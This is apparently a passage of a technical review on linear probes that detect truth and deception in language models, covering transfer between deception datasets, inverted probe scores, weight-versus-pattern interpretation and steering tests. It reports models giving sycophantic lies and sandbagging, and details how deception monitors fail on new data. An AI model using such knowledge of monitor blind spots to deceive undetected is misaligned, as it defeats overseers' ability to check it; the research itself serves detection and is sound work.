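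*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites. If truth and falsehood have separate directions, reversing a truth probe doesn't produce the best falsehood probe. However, this comparison also used the ordinary cosine, so irrelevant dimensions may partly explain why the directions were not exact opposites.

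### Five kinds of truth and sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues studied transfer in Llama 3.3 70B with five types of true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions to record its own answers. Then they asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each lie with an honest case that used the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer.

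Probes fitted on any of the five types transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The 98% looks like a discovery about language models, but much of it follows from the mathematics. Ying and colleagues weighted by the covariance of all the test data, which includes the gap between the classes. For balanced Gaussian classes, their cosine equals

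c · √(1 + D²/4) / √(1 + c²D²/4)

This cosine always has the same sign as c. With D = 4 and c = 0.5, the cosine is 0.79 and the AUROC is 0.92. A straight line from 0.5 for an unrelated probe to the best probe's AUROC would predict 0.89, which is close. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves that the relation between the cosine and the AUROC is nearly linear because both are S-shaped functions of the same signal-to-noise ratio, which is c·D here. The paper's theory also predicts cases where the linearity fails.

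The weighted cosine therefore describes a transfer result geometrically more than it explains the result. Calculating it also requires a probe fitted on labelled target data, so it can't give the sign for a kind of deception that has no labelled data.

Comparing models before and after post-training, which includes instruction tuning, is more informative. Probes fitted on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions were also less similar in the chat models, so post-training seems to have made the representation of sycophantic lying less like that of other falsehoods. In two Qwen models, however, the drop in similarity appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the models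 and how much from the way the probes were fitted.

### Transfer between three deception datasets

Kumar's results on Gemma 3 include far more scores below chance. The first dataset contains factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, the second contains role-playing conversations, and the third comes from the MASK benchmark. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset, and the table gives the AUROCs on the other two.

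| Fitted on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → instructed | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

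With 200 honest and 200 deceptive test examples, the AUROC of a probe with no signal has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Six of the 24 scores are more than three standard deviations above 0.5, six are more than three below, and the other twelve are in between. The sign can also differ between sizes of the same model, as it does for the role-play probe, which ranks MASK examples well in the 4B model and backwards in the 27B model.

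Whether unrelated directions could produce a score as low as 0.147 depends on D and on how many dimensions matter in these datasets. The formula requires c·D to be about −1.48, so if D is 4, c is −0.37. In a space with 100 equally important dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes −0.37 very unlikely. With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.32, and −0.37 would be unremarkable. A larger D would need a c closer to zero, which is more likely to occur by chance. If many dimensions matter, the lowest scores suggest that the datasets share a feature with opposite signs, as the aliasing view would predict.

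Kumar concludes that the types of deception become more distinct as models grow. The table supports this only weakly, because the average transfer score rises from 0.53 for the 1B model to 0.55 for 4B and 0.58 for 12B, then falls to 0.42 for 27B.

Each probe used the layer where it worked best on its own dataset, which might not suit the target, so Kumar refitted the 12B and 27B probes on their original datasets at the target's best layer. The reported average fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 for the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 for the 27B model, so a poor choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the failures. But neither starting average matches the table, so the size of the change is uncertain.

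Kumar also rejects a single deception direction because a one-dimensional probe scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on the instructed dataset. That probe used the first principal component, which need not be related to deception. The ordinary probe is also a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998, so a single direction is enough within one dataset.

### Training on varied styles

A probe can fail even when the type of deception stays the same. Kumar kept the instruction to answer honestly or falsely but added a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." On the 27B model, the original probe's average score over eight styles fell to 0.485. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the fitting data and tested the new probe on the other four, where it averaged 0.983.

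Varied training accounts for only about 0.06 of the difference between 0.485 and 0.983. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe fitted without any styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. In the 4B model, the gain was also about 0.06, from 0.916 to 0.979.

Varied training helped the probe with styles absent from its training data, which supports the idea that narrow data causes some transfer failures. This result doesn't show whether different kinds of deception share a direction, because every example still had the same instruction to lie. A probe that detected this instruction in any style would have passed the test.

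### Text baselines below 0.5

Researchers often compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text, to check that the activations add something. This comparison is misleading when the text classifier scores below chance. Kumar reports that the probe's advantage over the text classifier grew from 0.442 in the 1B model to 0.522 in the 27B model, and notes that baselines below 0.5 inflated the figures for the two largest models. The inflation is small, since the implied baselines are about 0.486 and 0.478, both within one standard deviation of chance. Replacing them with 0.5 would lower the 27B advantage to 0.50.

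*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) contains a much more extreme case. It fitted a classifier to the wording of statements that one number is larger than another, and the classifier's accuracy on "smaller than" statements was 0.00. Presumably the classifier had learned that a statement is likely to be true if it starts with a big number, which is the reverse of what holds for "smaller than". For the same transfer, Marks and Tegmark's probes had accuracies of 0.07 on LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 on the 70B model. The 0.55 is barely better than chance, even though it is far above the text baseline. The 0.00 also means that wording alone, without any activations, can produce an inversion as complete as the one in the 13B model.

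### Changing only the instructions

Natarajan and colleagues raised a probe's score from below 0.5 to above it by changing the pair of instructions used to fit it. They first used a generic pair, which tells Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The resulting probe scored 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts, about three standard deviations below chance for a test of this size. They then fitted a probe on the same kind of facts with a different pair, which tells the model either to tell the truth even when it is inconvenient or to give the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. This probe scored 0.697.

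They fitted 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token selections to see which choices matter most. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options tried, and the Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the layer's small share doesn't show that the choice of layer rarely matters.

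Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should match probes to particular kinds of deception. Across ten test sets, the generic probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test labels to choose, so some of the improvement is luck. When they picked the best probe using half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, versus about 6% for a random pick. On synthetic data made for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

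Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, produced scores with an average pairwise correlation of 0.85, so the 16 probes don't represent 16 separate directions. The 0.374 may also have more to do with aliasing than with separate kinds of deception. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The generic probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies scores it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to a breach of the role, which would reverse its ranking wherever the role calls for a lie.

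### Choosing which components to keep

If a probe mixes features that transfer with features that don't, removing those that don't should help it generalize. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They split the activations into 100 principal components and, starting from none, repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's AUROC on a target dataset. They used target labels to choose the components, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data.

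Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe fitted on sandbagging itself. On reports about insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929. So a direction that works for both datasets existed, but ordinary fitting on role-playing data had not found it.

They also selected the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the sandbagging data, then fitted the weights on role-playing data as before. This probe scored below chance on sandbagging. The simplest explanation is that some components separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. If so, a probe's overall sign on new data depends on the balance between components that keep their sign and components that flip.

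This balance might also explain why an earlier test of role-playing probes on sandbagging gave 0.157, while Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with the same Llama model. Yoo and Skapars used a later layer, but their labels and fitting procedure also differed.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target labels. They had a language model describe the role-playing examples at each end of a component and rate how likely the contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. Probes fitted on the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. On sandbagging, they scored 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap.

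### No general direction, or one that training missed

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer is poor evidence against a general truth direction, and the results on negation support this argument. A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences can rank false negated sentences above true ones, even when a general truth direction ranks both kinds of sentence correctly.

Their positive evidence is that a probe fitted on all their datasets together performed about as well on each as the best probe fitted on a single dataset. They also repeatedly removed the general direction from the activations and fitted a new one, and found five perpendicular directions that each worked across all domains. After removing these and some directions shared by a few domains, they found that what remained could still separate true from false within one domain but was close to chance on the others.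 They conclude that general and specific directions coexist.

But a joint probe can succeed without any shared feature. If five datasets have class differences that are perpendicular and equally long, and activations vary equally in every direction, the sum of the five differences has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them. If the classes are six standard deviations apart, the formula gives a probe along this sum an AUROC of 0.97 on all five datasets, but 0.50 on a sixth whose difference is perpendicular to the others. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which would explain why steering along it didn't make the model more truthful.

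The two accounts make different predictions only for kinds of data the probe was not fitted on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this for factual correctness. With LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic regression probe fitted on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, was 82% accurate there but only 54% on eight other datasets. They then fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight, which came from three other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model directly whether an answer was correct. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

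A sum of unrelated directions shouldn't improve accuracy on new tasks, so the improvement is evidence that some of the signal is shared. But a language model wrote many of the wrong answers in both the fitting and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise its style.

The evidence for a direction shared by different kinds of deception is weaker. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe fitted on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, but changing the language doesn't necessarily change the type of lie. In the chat version of Llama 70B, probes fitted on ordinary truths scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lies. Adding sycophantic examples to the fitting data fixes that, but it doesn't show how the new probe would rank a kind of deception that is still missing from the data.

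## Whether a probe's weights show what the model encodes

Besides testing a probe on new data, a researcher can inspect its weights. In a deception probe, an entry of the activation (one of its thousands of numbers) can have a large positive weight without rising when the model is deceptive. This can happen even if the probe is perfectly accurate and has the correct sign.

Neuroscientists make the same inference when they fit linear classifiers to recordings from many electrodes and read the weights as a map of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that such maps can be badly misleading. They distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter, such as a probe's weight vector, is a set of weights that extracts a signal from data. A pattern gives the amount that each entry in the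 data changes when the signal rises by one unit. A good filter has to pick up the signal and also cancel whatever else varies, and you can't tell from a single weight which of the two it helps with.

### Two small examples

Suppose an activation has just two entries, x₁ and x₂. Let s be the signal itself (in earlier formulas it was the probe's score), and let d be a distractor, meaning anything that varies independently of the signal, such as the topic of the text. If only x₁ contains the signal, we might have

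x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the weights 1 and −1 extract the signal perfectly. The two weights are equally large, but x₂ contains no information about s, so a probe using x₂ alone would score 0.5. Statisticians call an entry like x₂ a suppressor, because it helps only by cancelling noise in another entry. Its weight of −1 does not mean that the entry falls when the model is deceptive.

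Now suppose both entries contain the signal, but x₂ contains only half as much:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = 0.5s + d

The exact solution is 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 2s + 2d − s − 2d = s. The weight on x₂ is −2, although x₂ rises with s, because subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes all of the distractor but only half of the signal. Similarly, a perfect deception probe can have a negative weight on a neuron that becomes more active during deception.

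A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight on the entry with the signal. In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the averages of the two classes differ only in x₁, but linear discriminant analysis gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best weights for this kind of data. If the noise in the two entries has correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

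w₂/w₁ = −c·σ₁/σ₂

No term on the right-hand side involves the concept, so the sign of a suppressor's weight depends only on how its noise correlates with the noise elsewhere. In the example by Haufe and colleagues, c is about −0.77 and σ₁/σ₂ is about 2.6, which gives the ratio of 2.

### From the weights to the pattern

Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σₓ, and dividing by the variance of the probe's score:

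a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the score, so it is positive if the two tend to rise together. Σₓ includes the difference between the classes, unlike the covariance matrix used in linear discriminant analysis.

Let s have a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4. In the suppressor example, x₁ then has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. With weights of 1 and −1, we get

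5(1) + 4(−1) = 1

4(1) + 4(−1) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), so the suppressor has disappeared. In the example where both entries contain the signal, the variances are 5 and 4.25 and the covariance is 4.5. With weights of 2 and −2, we get

5(2) + 4.5(−2) = 1

4.5(2) + 4.25(−2) = 0.5

The pattern is (1, 0.5), which matches the amounts of s in the two entries and restores the positive sign of x₂. Dividing by the variance of the score changes nothing because the score equals s, which has variance 1.

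If the entries are uncorrelated within each class, the weights from linear discriminant analysis have the same signs as the pattern. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

### Tests with a known answer

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regressions to 100 such datasets. The weights were large and mostly negative in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were also stable across datasets, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

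Without a penalty on large weights, the weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. Two kinds of penalty raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, and the covariance correction raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't necessarily remove suppressors, because the classifier may need them for its best performance, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out.

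Wilming and colleagues checked whether other explanation methods avoid the problem. One method deletes an entry and measures how much the classifier's error grows, and another shuffles the entry's values between examples. Both assign importance to the suppressor, x₂, whenever the noise is correlated, while the pattern gives it exactly zero. The deletion method correctly shows that the classifier gets worse without x₂, but that doesn't mean x₂ carries the concept.

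Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, ran a similar test inside image classifiers. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions and found the timestamp's true direction by comparing the activations with and without it. At all 13 layers they examined in one network, the pattern was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two sets of images better.

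Researchers often test whether a concept raises or lowers a network's score for a class by taking the dot product of the concept's direction with the gradient of that score. Pahde and colleagues also found a case where using a probe's weights as that direction gave the wrong sign. They built synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings. For some of the birds defined by their wings, noise in the probe's weights made the wings appear to count against the correct class.

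### Logistic regression and the difference of means

For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern has a simple form. Let δ be the difference of the class means and Σ the covariance within each class, so that w = Σ⁻¹δ. With two equally common classes, Σₓ = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, and therefore

Σₓw = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ

The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern points along δ. Logistic regression approximates the same filter if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and there is plenty of data. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data because logistic regression estimates the filter, while the difference of means estimates the pattern.

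In the example where both entries contain the signal, the filter (2, −2) and the pattern (1, 0.5) are 72 degrees apart. If s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d is Gaussian, the filter has an AUROC of 1. The difference of means gives the score x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.25s + 1.5d, and the distractor term lowers its AUROC to 0.72.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found gaps of this size in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a family of directions,

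w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives the covariance a large influence, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. On true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews, the best direction in the family had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. This suggests that much of a good probe's accuracy comes from cancelling other variation, which is also what makes its individual weights hard to interpret. (For steering, directions closer to the difference of means worked better.)

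Logistic regression and the difference of means sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between the two directions for compassion on a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 on Llama but 0.80 on Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes the lower cosine on Qwen to greater overlap between that model's honest and dishonest examples. A strong penalty on large weights also pulls the logistic regression direction towards the difference of means.

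Logistic regression and the difference of means both give the positive class the higher average score on the fitting data, so the angle between their directions is always below 90 degrees. But individual weights can have opposite signs in the two directions, so the two probes can order the classes differently on new data. Suppose that in a new dataset the positive class's mean is higher by 1 in x₂ and the same in x₁. The positive class's average score is then higher by 0.5 under the difference of means, with direction (1, 0.5), but lower by 2 under logistic regression, with direction (2, −2). The choice of fitting method alone can therefore determine whether a probe inverts.

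### When two probes for one concept look opposed

A negative cosine between two probes doesn't show that the model represents their concepts as opposites. Compare the data above with a second dataset in which the signal appears in the same way but the distractor affects x₁ four times as strongly:

x₁ = s + 4d

x₂ = 0.5s + d

Here the exact solution is −x₁ + 4x₂ = s. The probes (2, −2) and (−1, 4) have a cosine of −0.86, an angle of about 149 degrees, yet both recover s exactly. The pattern is (1, 0.5) in both datasets, and only the noise differs. This difference changes the weight on x₁ from 2 to −1, although x₁ rises with s in both datasets.

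The first probe would not invert on the second dataset either. Its score there is 2x₁ − 2x₂ = s + 6d, and its AUROC is about 0.55, which is poor but above chance. The covariance-weighted cosine is positive on both datasets and would have predicted this.

Comparing differences of means avoids this problem, and differences of means also tend to be more stable than logistic regression weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its topics into two halves, fitted a direction to each half and measured how well the two directions agreed. For English text on the model it calls E2B, the agreement was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for logistic regression weights. For Hausa, the figures were 0.708 and 0.298. Neither method was reliable for Yoruba, where they were 0.105 and −0.016. A cosine near zero between two probes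 may therefore only mean that at least one of them is a bad estimate. The comparison used a fixed penalty and did not choose layers for the stability of the probe weights, so logistic regression might do better with other settings.

### Limits of the correction

The covariance correction removes suppressors, but it can't remove anything correlated with the label. For example, the true bit and the prescribed answer have the same pattern on the ally trials of the ally and rival game.

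Careful choice of data can help with this. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) looked for the direction that represents a land or water background in an image model. They showed the model each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, so that the type of bird couldn't contribute to the difference of means.

The pattern also changes with the dataset. For instance, the pattern for truth includes the polarity-sensitive direction if every sentence is affirmative, but not if half are negated.

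The correction is also limited because it describes the probe's score, which may be a poor measure of the concept. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. For the same reason, a difference-of-means probe shouldn't be corrected. Multiplying the weights (1, 0.5) from the earlier example by the covariance gives (7.25, 6.625). This makes the two entries look almost equally related to the signal, because the score contains a lot of the distractor and the pattern reflects it.

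The pattern also can't show which end of a probe should be named after the concept, because reversing a probe reverses its score and therefore its pattern. If a truth probe inverts on a new dataset, so that high scores go with falsehood, a pattern computed there still shows only which entries rise with the score. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each entry in the pattern, on the grounds that the sign can still depend on the class labels, the penalty and correlations between sources.

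Two probes that give every example the same score have the same pattern, even if their weights are very different. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticizes the method for this and considers models whose weights are fixed at zero across large areas of an image. Such a model ignores those areas, but they can still appear in its pattern if they are correlated with the areas it uses.

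The correction also assumes that the signal adds a fixed vector to the data. This describes electrodes on the scalp well, because signals from different parts of the brain add up there. It is less certain for a concept in a language model. If deception raised an entry in half of the deceptive examples and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the class means would be equal and the pattern would be zero at that entry, even though the entry responds to deception. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models.

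Even an accurate pattern only shows which entries vary with the concept, not which of them the model uses.

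## Whether the sign of a readout predicts the effect of an intervention

Researchers can test what a model uses by steering it. If adding a direction makes the model more truthful and subtracting it makes the model less truthful, this supports the name "truth" in a way that correlation can't, because the true statements in ordinary data may also be the probable or obedient ones. The input text stays the same in a steering test, so the added vector must have caused any change in the output.

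Adding αw to an activation raises the probe's score by α|w|² whatever w represents, so a test of whether the readout's sign predicts an intervention's effect has to measure what the model does, not the probe's score.

### How to run a steering test

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) fitted directions for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B, then used them for both detection and steering.

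They chose where to steer by adding a difference-of-means direction at each layer in turn and picking the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect. For deception, these were layers 11 to 15, which include the best layer for detection, layer 12. For the other two behaviours, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 and detection at layers 19 and 20. A researcher who steers only at the layers where a probe detects the behaviour best could miss the effect.

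Directions from different fitting methods have different lengths, so the dose needs a common unit. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a dose of +1 covers the gap between the average example without the behaviour and the average example with it. They tested doses from −2 to +2. Testing both positive and negative doses matters because if both raise deception, the result doesn't support the direction's sign.

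To measure the effect, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the tokens of that transcript, and asked whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. With P = P(YES) − P(NO), averaged over transcripts, the effect is

(P_steered − P_without) / (P_with − P_without)

If P is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.4 for steered honest ones, the effect is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model also wrote new replies under steering, and a second language model rated them for the behaviour and for coherence.

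Coherence ratings are necessary because strong enough steering damages the text. On role-playing transcripts, steering along the difference-of-means direction raised the deception measure by 0.349 at +2 and by 0.116 at −2, while coherence fell to 4.12 and 2.96 out of 10, respectively. Damage to the text could explain why the measure rose in both directions. Bajwa and Poesio point out that the transcripts were honest before steering, so negative steering had no deception to remove.

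Another check is to add random vectors of the same length as the one added along the probe direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the direction the output depends on, so its effect should be small. If random directions change the output as much as the probe direction does, the size of the push probably matters more than what the direction represents. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so random combinations of those directions make a stricter comparison.

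### Why the two signs can differ

For a small push, the change in the output is approximately

Δoutput ≈ α·g·v

where v is the added vector and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The sign of a probe's readout depends on a different dot product, w·δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. Nothing forces the two to agree, even when v = w.

The sign of a readout can fail to predict the effect of an intervention just because filters and patterns differ. In the earlier example, the filter (2, −2) read the signal perfectly, and the pattern was (1, 0.5). If the later layers depend only on the second entry, then g = (0, 1). Adding the filter then changes the output by −2 per unit of dose, which is the wrong direction, while adding the pattern changes it by +0.5.

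Bajwa and Poesio saw a reversal of this kind. Their logistic regression probe for deception had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, a set of 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. Steering along the probe's direction should have raised the model's judgement of deception, but lowered it from +0.087 at a dose of −2 to −0.087 at +2. Steering along the difference of means raised it as expected, from −0.064 to +0.046. All these effects are less than a tenth of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

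The sign of an intervention's effect can also depend on which output the researcher measures. In the sycophancy test on arithmetic, a dose of +1 along the difference of means lowered the model's judgement that a transcript was sycophantic by 0.92. The same dose raised the rated sycophancy of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, but coherence fell to 4.17, which makes the high rating hard to interpret. A researcher who names a direction "sycophancy" therefore needs to specify whether adding it makes the model judge text to be more sycophantic or write more sycophantic replies.

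### The same push at different points in a conversation

The gradient g depends on the activation, so the same intervention can have opposite effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using the scripted conversations that had reversed their factuality probe's readout.

That probe's direction came from activations recorded after the answer, so they couldn't use it to steer in the usual way. Instead, they used the same generic questions to fit a new direction at the token just before the answer. This new direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No".

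With no preceding conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes", as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the effect had the same sign before and after the conversation, so passing the test in one long context doesn't guarantee passing it in another.

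This is good evidence that a direction's effect can reverse without a change to the model's weights. It is weaker evidence about factuality, because "Yes" was the right answer to only half of the questions. The direction predicts an answer, and Lampinen and colleagues say the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the factuality representations they studied earlier.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

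Reversals also occur among inputs of the same kind. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 multiple-choice datasets covering traits such as willingness to be corrected and preference for immediate rewards. They computed each steering vector as the difference in mean activations at the answer token, then added it with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

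For each input, they took the logit (the model's raw score) of the answer showing the trait, subtracted the logit of the other answer, and fitted a line to these differences across the doses. They call an input anti-steerable if the slope is negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues made "A" the trait's answer in half of the examples and "B" in the rest, so a vector that merely pushed the model towards "A" would move half of the inputs the wrong way. This could explain a share near one half. The letter or word used for the desired answer did explain much of the variation in some datasets, although the preferred option differed between them. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. Balancing the training examples didn't prevent the bias.

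*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets, using a single dose of 1. About a third of all inputs moved the opposite way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. The paper also compares seven prompt formats for fitting the vectors. Every format had a positive average effect, but none clearly solved the problem.

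Two measurements predicted on which datasets steering would be reliable. The first was how closely the activation differences of individual example pairs aligned with the steering vector. If two pairs differ by +1 along some direction and a third by −1, the average is positive, but a push along that direction may well move the third input the wrong way. The second was how far apart the two classes lay along the vector, relative to their spread. A good readout along the difference of means is therefore some evidence that steering will be reliable, although this finding comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions and applies more to whole datasets than to individual inputs.

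*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 thesis with nearly the same title, compared vectors fitted on small subsets with one fitted on 500 examples. On datasets where steering worked well, the vectors generally needed fewer examples to get close to the 500-example vector. Researchers can make this comparison before they try steering. If the vector's direction keeps changing as they add examples, steering may work poorly.

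Papers use "anti-steerable" in different senses. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses it for prompts that barely respond at ordinary doses, which were about a quarter of those it tested. A dose of 8 almost always moved the answer scores but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. That quarter therefore can't be compared with the third of inputs that moved backwards in the test by Braun and colleagues.

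The same paper shows that a negative cosine between two steering vectors doesn't predict opposite effects. It compared vectors from different datasets by direction accuracy, a measure of steering in the intended direction. For the self-awareness dataset, the best vector came from a corrigibility dataset. Its accuracy was 72.6%, although its cosine with the self-awareness vector was −0.42. For four of the five target datasets, the best vector came from another dataset.

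### More truth or more of one answer

A constant push that only makes one answer more likely can look like a change in truthfulness. Suppose a model is given six yes/no questions, three with "Yes" as the right answer and three with "No". If L is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", the model answers "Yes" when L is positive.

| Right answer | L before | After a push towards "Yes" | After a push towards the right answer |
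|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| No | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| No | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Number correct | 4 | 4 | 6 |

On the first three questions alone, either push raises the number of correct answers from two to three. Across all six, the push towards "Yes" corrects one answer and makes another wrong.

If the later layers respond linearly, adding the same vector to every activation changes L by the same amount on every question, so it can produce only the push towards "Yes". To make the model more truthful on both kinds of question, the later layers must combine the added vector with information about the right answer. A direction for "answer honestly" could work this way.

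Adding a direction for "this statement is true" could make the model treat every statement as true, so it would answer "Yes" more often whether or not the statement was true. A direction that simply pushes the model towards "Yes" would have the same effect. Balanced items can therefore rule out a general increase in truthfulness, but they can't distinguish a change in the represented truth value from an answer bias. Asking "Is this statement false?" could help, because a model that now treats the statement as true should answer "No", while a model pushed towards "Yes" should answer "Yes".

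Jayabahu found this ambiguity in the ally and rival game. In the version where Qwen2.5-14B had to infer the secret bit, increasing the dose along the ally-fitted direction from −0.535 to +0.535 times the median activation length raised the rate of truthful answers to rivals from 0.526 to 0.689 when the bit was 1. When the bit was 0, the same increase lowered the rate from 0.186 to 0.114. Pooling the two groups would show 49 more truthful answers, which would look like a small gain in honesty.

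Stronger pushes at layer 24 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B made the pattern complete. With a positive push, every answer to a rival was "1", and with a negative push, every answer was "0", each written as the letter that the trial's code assigned to that value. Because the codes were random, a preference for one letter can't explain this result, but a preference for one value could.

Choosing the sign of the push from the correct answer doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher would then be supplying the truth. Pushing towards "1" when the bit is 1 and towards "0" when it is 0 would make the model truthful even if the direction encoded only which answer the model gives.

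The deception measure Bajwa and Poesio used has a related weakness. They steered only transcripts that lacked the behaviour, so "NO" was always the right judgement and any push towards "YES" counted as an effect. They steered the transcript but not the final question, which makes a direct push on the answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Good readouts that steer poorly

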